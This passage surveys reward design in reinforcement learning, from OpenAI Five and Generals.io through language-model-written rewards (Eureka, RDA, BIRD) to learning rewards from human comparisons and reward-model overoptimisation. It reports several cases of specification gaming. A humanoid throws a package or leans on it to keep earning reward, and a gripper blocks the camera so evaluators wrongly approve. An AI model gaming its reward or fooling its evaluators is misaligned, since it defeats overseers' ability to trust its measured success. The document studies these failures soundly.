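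Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded only the final result. They lengthened the horizon to an hour, so a win 45 minutes away kept about half its value. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a side rated about 8.3 points higher wins 80 per cent of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a scripted bot that can beat beginners and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG.

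This surprised the researchers, who considered the detailed rewards important for successful training. The agent needed far more games to reach the same level as one trained with the detailed reward. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have caught up in a run as long as OpenAI Five's, which took 180 days of training over ten months.

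### When the reward rises without more wins

The detailed reward also had drawbacks. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of games against the original version. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the detailed reward stayed about the same even though the win rate rose.

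The gap was wider in μRTS, a small strategy game for research. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) designed a reward by hand, similar to OpenAI Five's. It gives 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit, and 1 for each worker, each harvested resource and each valid attack. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point earned nearly the same total reward, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. Agents using one method of controlling units earned much more reward than agents using another because they harvested and built more, but they won about as often.

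A year earlier, in *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) had tried to use a detailed reward without making it the goal. They trained two agents on the same games. The helper learned from the detailed reward, and the main agent learned only from the sparse one. At first the helper chose 95 per cent of the moves, so the main agent saw some successes early on. The helper's share then fell, in most versions to zero.

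In one task the agent had to produce combat units. Agents with only the sparse reward almost never did. Those with the detailed reward harvested everything first, because harvesting also earned reward. A typical one had three combat units at step 1,410. A guided agent harvested and built at the same time, and had three at step 890.

In another task the agent had to defeat an opponent that moved largely at random. On a scale from −1 for always losing to 1 for always winning, agents averaged −0.07 with the sparse reward, 0.08 with the detailed one and 0.52 with the best version of guidance. Results varied widely between runs, and guidance failed in this task when the helper withdrew too soon. The designer therefore has to tune when the helper withdraws, but a bad choice doesn't change the main agent's goal.

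### Letting the weights evolve

Another option is to let a program search for the weights. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this for capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. Two teams of two try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to base. Each agent sees the game as pixels and acts 4,500 times per game.

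An agent's reward function was a table of 13 numbers, one for each kind of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. The researchers chose the events and whether each number started positive or negative. The program drew the starting sizes at random between 0.1 and 10.

Thirty agents trained together using population-based training, playing with and against one another. From time to time, the program used the results to estimate which of two agents was stronger. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward numbers and learning settings. Each copied reward number and learning setting then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. Each agent learned to maximise its own reward, and the selection kept the rewards of agents that won. Singh and colleagues had posed the same two-level problem for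 their hungry and thirsty agents, but they tested each candidate reward in separate lifetimes. Here the rewards changed while the agents learned.

The best weights depended on the stage of training. Early on, the agents received a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The agents also defended their own base more often late in training.

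Teams of two trained agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than teams of two human players. Two professional games testers practised against the agents for twelve hours and won only 25 per cent of games on new maps, though they found a way to win consistently on one fixed map.

Jaderberg and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. An agent that played only against itself and was rewarded for the final result learned nothing. When it was rewarded with the game's own points instead, it improved but levelled off below strong human players. The game awards 6 points for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up, but has no penalty for conceding a capture.

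These comparisons change the training partners and the network as well as the reward, but a side test comes closer to isolating the reward. Pairs of agents collected flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents, a variant they had not trained on. With population-based training and the game's own points, they collected 14 flags per match. Evolved rewards raised this to 23, and a new network with a slower and a faster part raised it to 37. At least as much of the improvement therefore came from the network as from the evolved rewards.

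### An agent that learned only from winning

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without detailed reward weights or an evolving population. In Generals.io, two players move armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only the squares next to its own territory, along with the opponent's total army and land. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, with no discounting. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, always against its current self. By contrast, OpenAI Five played 20 per cent of its games against older versions of itself, and some systems use leagues of opponents.

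The finished agent played on the game's public ladder for two months in the spring of 2026 and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5 per cent of its rated games (946 of 1,147), and about 70 per cent of its rated games against people rated 100 or higher. Up to September 2026, its record was 189–67 against the player the community regards as the best of all time, and 32–18 against the other top-rated human. The second record is less decisive, but a player only as strong as that opponent would do that well only about 3 per cent of the time.

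Two of the researchers had earlier trained an agent called zero v3 by imitating expert games and adding potential-based shaping. They reported at the time that self-play without shaping produced an overly aggressive style, and that the shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of games against the unshaped one. The new agent beat zero v3 by 22 games to 1, with the one loss due to a connection failure. The network, the simulator and the amount of training had all changed, so this match can't show what shaping contributes.

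Straka and colleagues tested that separately, on smaller boards and with a smaller network. They trained four pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent had the win/loss reward alone and the other also had a potential that rose with its share of the armies and land. After 24 hours, the agents with the potential led by an average of 150 points on chess's Elo rating scale and won 75 per cent of games against the agents without it. After 48 hours, they led by about 90 points and won 65 per cent.

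The four pairs varied widely around that average. At the end, two were about level, with gaps of 2 and −1 points, while the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 in the other two. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink further with more training, and the full agent trained on over ten times as many turns. Their expectation is plausible because potential-based shaping can only affect how quickly the agent finds the best policy. But they didn't train a shaped agent at full scale, so the win/loss agent may be weaker than a shaped one would have been.

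### What the designers still supplied

On a full-size board the generals start at least 17 steps apart. An agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general from that distance, and Straka and colleagues found it ineffective to start training there. They therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easy to hard. The generals began 2–6 steps apart, and the distance grew in stages to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. Training advanced to the next stage when the agent won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random.

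In the 60-square corridor, a random walker that starts three squares from the goal needs about 350 steps on average to reach it, a tenth as many as from the far end, and it often gets there within a few steps. Once the agent has learned the last few squares, the designer can move the start farther from the goal.

A curriculum can thus replace some reward shaping. Without one, a designer might have added a reward for approaching the enemy, with the same risk as the bicycle's reward for progress. A curriculum changes where the game starts but not the reward, so the agent cannot earn anything by staying in an early stage. A poor choice of stages can still waste time or teach habits that don't suit the full game.

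OpenAI had used a similar technique for Roshan, a powerful monster in Dota 2. Early agents always lost to it, so they learned to stay away and kept doing so even after they had become strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that it was sometimes easy to kill. All five heroes had also started moving as one group, so the researchers added a penalty of 0.15 per second for heroes who left their assigned part of the map. A later test found that assigning heroes to parts of the map had helped little.

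Both the shaped and the unshaped Generals.io agents used the curriculum, so the 150-point lead measures what shaping adds to the curriculum. The result does not show that a win/loss reward alone is enough from the first game.

The designers also decided what the agent should remember. Its input includes every square it has seen, the enemy general's position once discovered, the last known size of each enemy army and the time since that army was last visible. It also includes the opponent's army and land totals over the past 512 turns, from which the agent can work out what is happening out of sight. The choice of features reflects the designers' judgement about which facts matter, though the features don't rate any position as good or bad.

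The researchers wrote a simulator that runs up to 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor, about 4,900 times as fast as the earlier simulator on a 64-thread machine. The settings they report imply that the agent trained on about 40 billion turns. At the website's pace of two turns per second, playing them would take more than 600 years.

### Whether winning alone would be enough in longer games

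The three experiments with a win-only reward had very different results, but they also differed in how much of the final reward reached the start of the game.

| Game | Decisions per game | Discount factor | Value at the start of a win at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 4,500 | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | Learned nothing |
| Dota 2, small run | About 20,000 | 0.99996 | About 0.5 | Beat a scripted bot |
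| Generals.io | About 730 | 1 | 1 | First on the ladder |

With 30 seconds left in a five-minute game, the discount factor that Jaderberg and colleagues report reduces a win to only 1 per cent of its value. The agent therefore had almost no incentive to do anything useful before the last half-minute, so its failure in capture the flag is weak evidence against rewarding only wins. The Dota 2 run, with a much longer game and a suitable discount factor, did learn.

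Even so, Generals.io is a much easier case than Dota 2. Dota 2 games involve about 27 times as many decisions. In Generals.io, one player also controls the whole army, so there is no need to work out which of five teammates deserves credit for a win. The game has a team version, but Straka and colleagues haven't yet trained agents for it. In the two-player game, the result looks fairly robust, since three full-length runs with different training schedules reached similar strength.

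The amount of computation needed for practice may matter as much as the length of the game. OpenAI ran each game of Dota 2 at about half its normal speed and needed tens of thousands of processors to play enough games. Playing many more games to save the designer work is attractive when a game takes almost no computation, but much less so when each one takes up to two hours. The curriculum also requires starting games from any position the designer chooses, which is easy in a purpose-built simulator but often impossible with a physical robot or a car on a public road.

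## Rewards written by language models: from Eureka to a common benchmark

Robot tasks rarely end in a win or a loss, so roboticists still write dense rewards. Since 2023, many have used language models to write them. The model drafts a reward function as a short program, receives a report on the policy trained with it, and revises the program, much as human designers do by trial and error. Trying dozens of reward functions this way takes little human effort, but someone or something still has to decide which policy is best.

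### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, shows one round from an actual run. The task is to press a button, and it comes from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

1. The language model receives a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code. Any reward function that came with the simulator is absent. The model writes eight candidates as Python functions, which add up parts such as reaching the button and pressing it.
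2. A program checks that the candidates run. All eight pass.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each candidate, for a million steps.
4. The program tests the eight policies. The best one succeeds at the task 89 per cent of the time and the worst never does.
5. The program keeps the reward function that produced the best policy and tells the model how each part of it changed during training. The model writes a revised version, and the next round starts from there.

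The same model wrote both the best and the worst candidate from the same information. Like the experts on the small grid, it could not reliably distinguish good reward functions from bad ones before training. In terms of the reward design problem, the model proposes candidates for R, and their scores on the task metric M determine which one is selected.

### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) made this loop popular with *Eureka*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate 16 candidates per round for five rounds, and repeated the search five times, for up to 400 candidates per task. They tested it on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers, a drone and pairs of robot hands.

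GPT-4's reward functions did at least as well as the ones that researchers had written for the same tasks on 24 of the 29, or 83 per cent. The average normalised improvement was 52 per cent. For nine of the tasks, the normalised score was

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where each term is the task metric reached by training on that reward, and "sparse" means training on the task metric itself. A score of 1 matches the human-written reward. The average needs some care, because the score becomes very large when the human-written reward barely beats the sparse one. With values of 10 for sparse, 11 for human and 13 for Eureka, the score is 3. The count of 24 tasks doesn't have this problem.

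Ma and colleagues used training settings tuned for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards one advantage in the comparison. But Eureka could try hundreds of candidates and check each against the task metric. It also fitted its rewards to one learning algorithm, which risks the overfitting that Booth and colleagues had measured.

Revising the rewards helped, as did generating more of them. Two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than a single round of 32. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the report the model receives on each part of the reward. A part whose value stays flat throughout training is an obvious one to rewrite, whereas a success rate of 20 per cent doesn't show what to change.

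Eureka also used a curriculum to train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen rapidly. People still supplied the simulator, the task description and a program that scored the finished policy.

### A package thrown instead of pushed

HumanoidBench, a set of tests for a simulated humanoid robot, includes a package delivery task. The robot is instructed to walk to the package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that Eureka's policies got the package to the target 95 per cent of the time, but by kicking or throwing it. The success test only checks that the package is within 10 centimetres of the target, so a throw passes, and Eureka's feedback consists of numbers that don't describe how the package moved.

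The Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to judge the policy's behavior. RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with parts for each one. After training, it records three runs of each policy. The judge receives 20 images from a run, along with the values of the reward's parts, and scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, then revises the subtasks and the reward to address the failures in the judge's report.

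In one round on the package task, the humanoid crouched and pushed the box with its torso. The judge gave 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box, noting that hand contact was weak. RDA rewrote the subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout. The reward program rates each hand's contact from 0 to 1, and RDA then changed it to multiply the reward for moving the box by the lower rating. If the humanoid pushes with one hand and the ratings are 0.8 and 0, multiplying by their average would still give it 40% of that reward, but multiplying by the lower rating gives it none.

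The first reward program for this task had another fault, which a check on paper would have caught. It gives 8 for delivering the package, which ends the episode, and up to 1.1 per step for everything else, including having the package near the target. With the discount factor of 0.98, a steady 0.16 per step is worth

0.16 / (1 − 0.98) = 8.

A humanoid that stops just short of the target can collect a reward of more than 0.16 per step, so it earns more by never finishing. This is the stepping-stone problem again. In the example run, the package came to rest close to the target and the humanoid leaned on it until time ran out. By the end of the search, RDA's policies delivered the package every time.

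Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test. They also had a second vision-language model, GPT-4.1, rate how well videos of the finished policies followed the instruction, which they call alignment. These are the HumanoidBench results, with alignment on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | RDA alignment | RDA success | Eureka alignment | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 67% | 0.79 | 80% |
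| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 100% | 0.29 | 95% |
| Go through a door | 0.17 | 0% | 0.29 | 0% |
| Basketball lay-up | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 | 33% |

RDA's average alignment was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.16 for the benchmark's human-written dense rewards. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two automated methods were much closer, with RDA at 0.95 and Eureka at 0.87.

The basketball result casts doubt on GPT-4.1's ratings. The model gave full marks to policies that never succeeded, although its instructions reserved the top two ratings for attempts that achieve the goal. More than half of RDA's lead in average alignment on HumanoidBench comes from this task. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as evaluator to reduce bias, since GPT-5 had written the rewards and judged them during the search. But both models come from OpenAI and may make similar mistakes.

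The package result is more convincing, because a thrown package is easy to see. On that task and one other, adding video analysis to an otherwise similar version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. However, the search took 240 to 360 hours on a single graphics processor for each HumanoidBench task, mostly because every candidate needs its own training run.

### How well vision-language models judge robots

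*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms, from 14 public sources. The models had to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

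The models judged success accurately when an object had visibly moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on whether parts had made contact. A peg that is fully in its hole may differ from one that isn't by a few dozen pixels. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the important region raised the best model's score by only about 2 points. The thirteen models tested did not include the largest current ones, which may do better.

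Judges can also be too strict. In *OSCAR* (2026), a project on simulating robots with generated video, GPT-5 recognised 90 per cent of failures but only 66 per cent of successes in 100 real clips. Its balanced accuracy was 0.78, almost the same as the best result in FailBench, but with the opposite bias. Explaining an outcome seems to be harder. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked four models to classify how attempts had ended, and none got more than about 63 per cent right. Gemini 3.1 reported contact more than half the time when the gripper had touched nothing.

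The choice of judge can have a large effect on learning. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey and to open a drawer, using different judges' scores directly as the reward. The arm's initial success rates were 5 per cent with the monkey and 10 per cent with the drawer. With a person as judge, they rose to 75 and 90 per cent. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, they rose to 10 and 45 per cent, and with a smaller model that the researchers had trained to score robot videos, to 50 and 80 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the gap between the small model and the person is uncertain, but the gap between the person and the Google model is too wide to be chance.

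RDA uses its judge more cautiously, to choose between reward programs instead of rewarding the policy directly, so the policy can't gradually learn to exploit the judge's errors. The search can still select a policy that the judge happens to overrate.

### Six methods under the same conditions

By 2026 there were many variants of this loop, each tested with its own language model, tasks and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare them. The researchers rewrote 14 published methods as settings of one shared program, so that methods that choose a winner in the same way use the same code to do it.

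They compared six of these on 21 tasks: ten from Meta-World; five with simple bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator; four from Assistax, where a robot helps a simulated patient; and two from HumanoidBench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

Eureka and RDA both keep the best candidate from each round. REvolve maintains several groups of rewards and mixes or alters their members. RF-Agent explores a tree of revisions, and R* splices parts of one reward into another. CARD writes one reward at a time. Before training, it checks whether the reward scores stored successful runs above failed ones. This check resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient but uses success labels instead of a person's ranking.

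REvolve did best on every set of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect given its much smaller budget.

Later rounds helped less and less, probably because most revisions only adjusted the weights in a sum. In a separate test of Eureka, the researchers divided 16 candidates among different numbers of rounds, from one to 16. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On the three harder tasks, a single round did worst, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that revision helps.

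The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward function. The distance mostly stayed the same or grew over five rounds, and it did not predict how well the policy performed.

### Thirty design choices and two simple recipes

To find out what makes a method work, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* took 30 design choices and switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. The tests covered nine tasks, with five searches for each combination. Four choices clearly helped:

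- testing the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work.

With 30 choices and 95 per cent confidence intervals, chance alone would produce about one apparent improvement, so most of the four are probably real. The other 26 may still help a little, since nine tasks are too few to detect small effects. They include giving the model the simulator's source code, giving it advice on writing rewards, and keeping 16 candidates instead of one. Splitting candidates into separate groups didn't clearly help either, although REvolve does this and was the strongest published method. New methods continue to add structure. *R^2E* (2026), for example, divides the search among three specialised roles and stores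 the best rewards in a shared pool.

The researchers then built a method of their own from simple parts. They started with RDA and tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks. The last one, ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. It makes five additions:

- the model describes its design before writing the code;
- the program tests the policy from the point in training where its reward was highest;
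- the judge scores on a continuous scale;
- the judge sees the simulator's state as well as the images;
- the current best reward stays in place until another beats it.

A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward (the "reference reward") or by Meta-World's success test, instead of by the judge's rating. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the researchers left out every task they had used during development, so it is unlikely that the recipes merely suit those tasks. However, an older method had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks left after excluding one that every method solved.

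Part of ERA-S's lead over REvolve may come from extra training. ERA-S starts each policy from the best one found so far, while REvolve starts from scratch, so a policy in the fifth round of ERA-S may have had up to five times as much training as one from REvolve. However, starting from the best policy did not clearly help in the test of 30 choices. RDA also starts from its best policy, so this can't explain ERA-U's lead over RDA.

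ERA-U never uses the benchmark score during a search. But the researchers used that score to choose among the 24 variations, so a human-written measure of success still shaped the method.

### What two people saw in the videos

To check whether the benchmark scores reflected the intended behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated completion (whether the policy did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Like Kendall's tau, the rank correlation in the last column ranges from −1 to 1.

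| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, people gave much lower ratings because they didn't consider the movement to be walking or crawling.

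Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but the humanoids flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To test whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the fault lies in the benchmark's expert-written reward, which the automated methods treated as the goal.

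The most alarming case came from Assistax, where a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause a real patient severe pain. Another Assistax reward function, meant to reflect human preferences, gave the policy a low score.

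The study is small, and both raters worked on the project and knew its purpose. They agreed less about naturalness (rank correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83). These limits matter most for borderline cases. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so other raters would be unlikely to reverse the result. Across the whole sample, only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings.

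Claude Opus 5, the judge in RDA and ERA-U, rated the best policies less accurately than the two people did. Its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, almost double its error on other policies, while the human error stayed near 0.23 throughout. Faults in the benchmark could explain some of the difference, but they should affect the human figures too. A judge with this weakness gives the search less guidance as the policies improve.

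### More search, and who judges it

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* argues for more automated search, citing Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research. Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human insight. The researchers see two small parallels. Searching with a language model produces better rewards than writing them by hand, and searching over the method's design works better than relying on intuition. Many design choices they expected to help made no clear difference, while a modest search produced the two strongest methods. They expect a larger search to do considerably better.

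The first parallel has more evidence behind it than the second, which rests on one search of 24 variations. The leading variations were too close to separate, so the researchers still relied partly on intuition to decide which to build on. The good results on unseen tasks do support their conclusion.

A designer who searches over more candidate rewards must still decide how to measure success, and errors in that measure become more harmful. Suppose that one candidate reward in a hundred leads to a policy that fools the judge into giving it the top score. The chance of getting at least one such policy is 1 per cent with a single candidate, 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent, with 40, and about 98 per cent with 400. Candidates from one search are not independent, so the real figures would differ, but the risk still grows with the number tried.

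The BIRD researchers share this concern and expect stronger language models to widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless the search also accounts for naturalness. They recommend giving judges the quantities that a video doesn't show, such as speed when the task is about speed. Human inspection also helped in their own work, when people watched the clips and discovered that the vision-language judge had been scoring some in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

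## Rewards learned from people: the simulated backflip and after

The BIRD researchers watched videos to check rewards that a language model had written. People's judgements can also replace a written reward. Someone demonstrates a task or compares attempts at it, and a program searches for a reward function that fits the demonstrations or comparisons. The designer doesn't have to choose the numbers, but the judgements cover only a small part of what a policy might do, and the program has to infer the rest.

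### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning takes expert behaviour as given and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. The condition is that in every state the expert's action must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. A state's worth is the return the expert goes on to earn from it. Oh derives this condition in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

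Many reward functions meet this condition. Suppose an expert in the four-square corridor walks straight from A to G. The walk is optimal under a reward of 1 for entering G, a reward of 100 for entering G, or a penalty of 1 for every step. It is also optimal under a reward of 0 everywhere, because every state is then worth 0 and all behavior is equally good, but an agent trained on that reward would learn nothing.

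The other candidates seem interchangeable until the environment changes. For example, a door to the left of A could end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that gets a reward of −1 per step has a return of −1 if it goes through the door and −2.71 if it walks to G, so it takes the door. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for entering G has a return of 0 if it takes the door and 0.81 if it walks to G, so it walks to G. No number of demonstrations in the original corridor could have shown which of these rewards the expert had.

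Researchers therefore add a second criterion. Maximum-margin methods favour rewards that put the expert's policy well ahead of the alternatives, and *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, lists Ng and Russell's method among them. Later methods assume that the expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not every time. Under this assumption, an expert with a reward of 0 everywhere would move at random, so a steady walk to G rules that reward out. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach determines the reward except for any potential-based shaping.

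Li and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on expert answers, training it to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). Li and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model's own probabilities contain a reward for every token. They used

log π_tuned(token) − log π_half(token),

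where π_half is the same model halfway through fine-tuning. Without the second term, every token would have a reward of zero or less, and the model would learn to give short answers. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and the researchers altered a correct answer to multiply by 2.2 instead. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most of the tokens around it barely changed. Further training on these rewards improved all four models tested.

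Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks better.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system around such comparisons. Three processes run at the same time:

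1. The policy acts in the environment and learns from the rewards that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives a number for each step, and adding these up over a clip gives the clip's total, R. The researchers assumed that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

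P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B, so a less probable choice changes the model more. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, as with Elo ratings in chess, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

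People also make mistakes when the right choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71 and limits any prediction to at most 0.95.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores. On the simulated robot tasks, the reward model also did much better when trained on comparisons than on exact scores from the simulator, probably because the size of the scores varied so much.

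### The backflip and the games

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, it could flip, land upright and flip again. Nobody had written a reward function for this, and it isn't obvious how to write one. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and the evidence that the robots learned these behaviours is a set of videos.

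In tasks with a known reward function, the reward was hidden from the agent but used to measure success. For most tasks, paid contractors compared clips after reading a description of one or two sentences. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked about as well as training on the true reward. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback did better than 700 automatic comparisons based on the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

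Results were more mixed on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Agents learned something in most games but often did worse than agents trained on the game's score. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because clips of one or two seconds are hard to judge in that game. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so training on the score went badly. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements did better. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run.

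In both Ant and Enduro, people shaped the reward without writing a formula. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one game cost about $25.

The researchers also had to remove some hints about the goal from the environments. A simulator normally ends the episode when a robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal even if the agent never sees a reward.

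### Two ways to fool a learned reward

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only from clumsy early behaviour. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevents this, because people then see the new behaviour and can rate it lower.

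Fresh comparisons don't help if the people making them are mistaken. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly learned their mistaken judgements. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, but they could do this only because they had noticed the problem. The vision-language models used to judge robot videos have similar trouble detecting whether two things touch.

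### Why the true score rises and then falls

Developers of language models later adopted this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model trained on their choices scores new answers. Training the language model too hard on those scores makes its answers worse, a problem called over-optimisation.

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require a huge number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

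They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed these curves:

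- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
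| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Someone watching only the small model's score would see it improve all the way down the table. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. It still held, which is more convincing than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, and noise accounts for the other point. As the model's score rises, the true score rises half as much on average, but it doesn't fall.

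Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Choosing longer answers helps at first. With more optimisation, the answers become longer than any in the training data, and extra length no longer improves them, but the model still rewards it. The Pong agents had likewise moved beyond the behaviour that people had judged.

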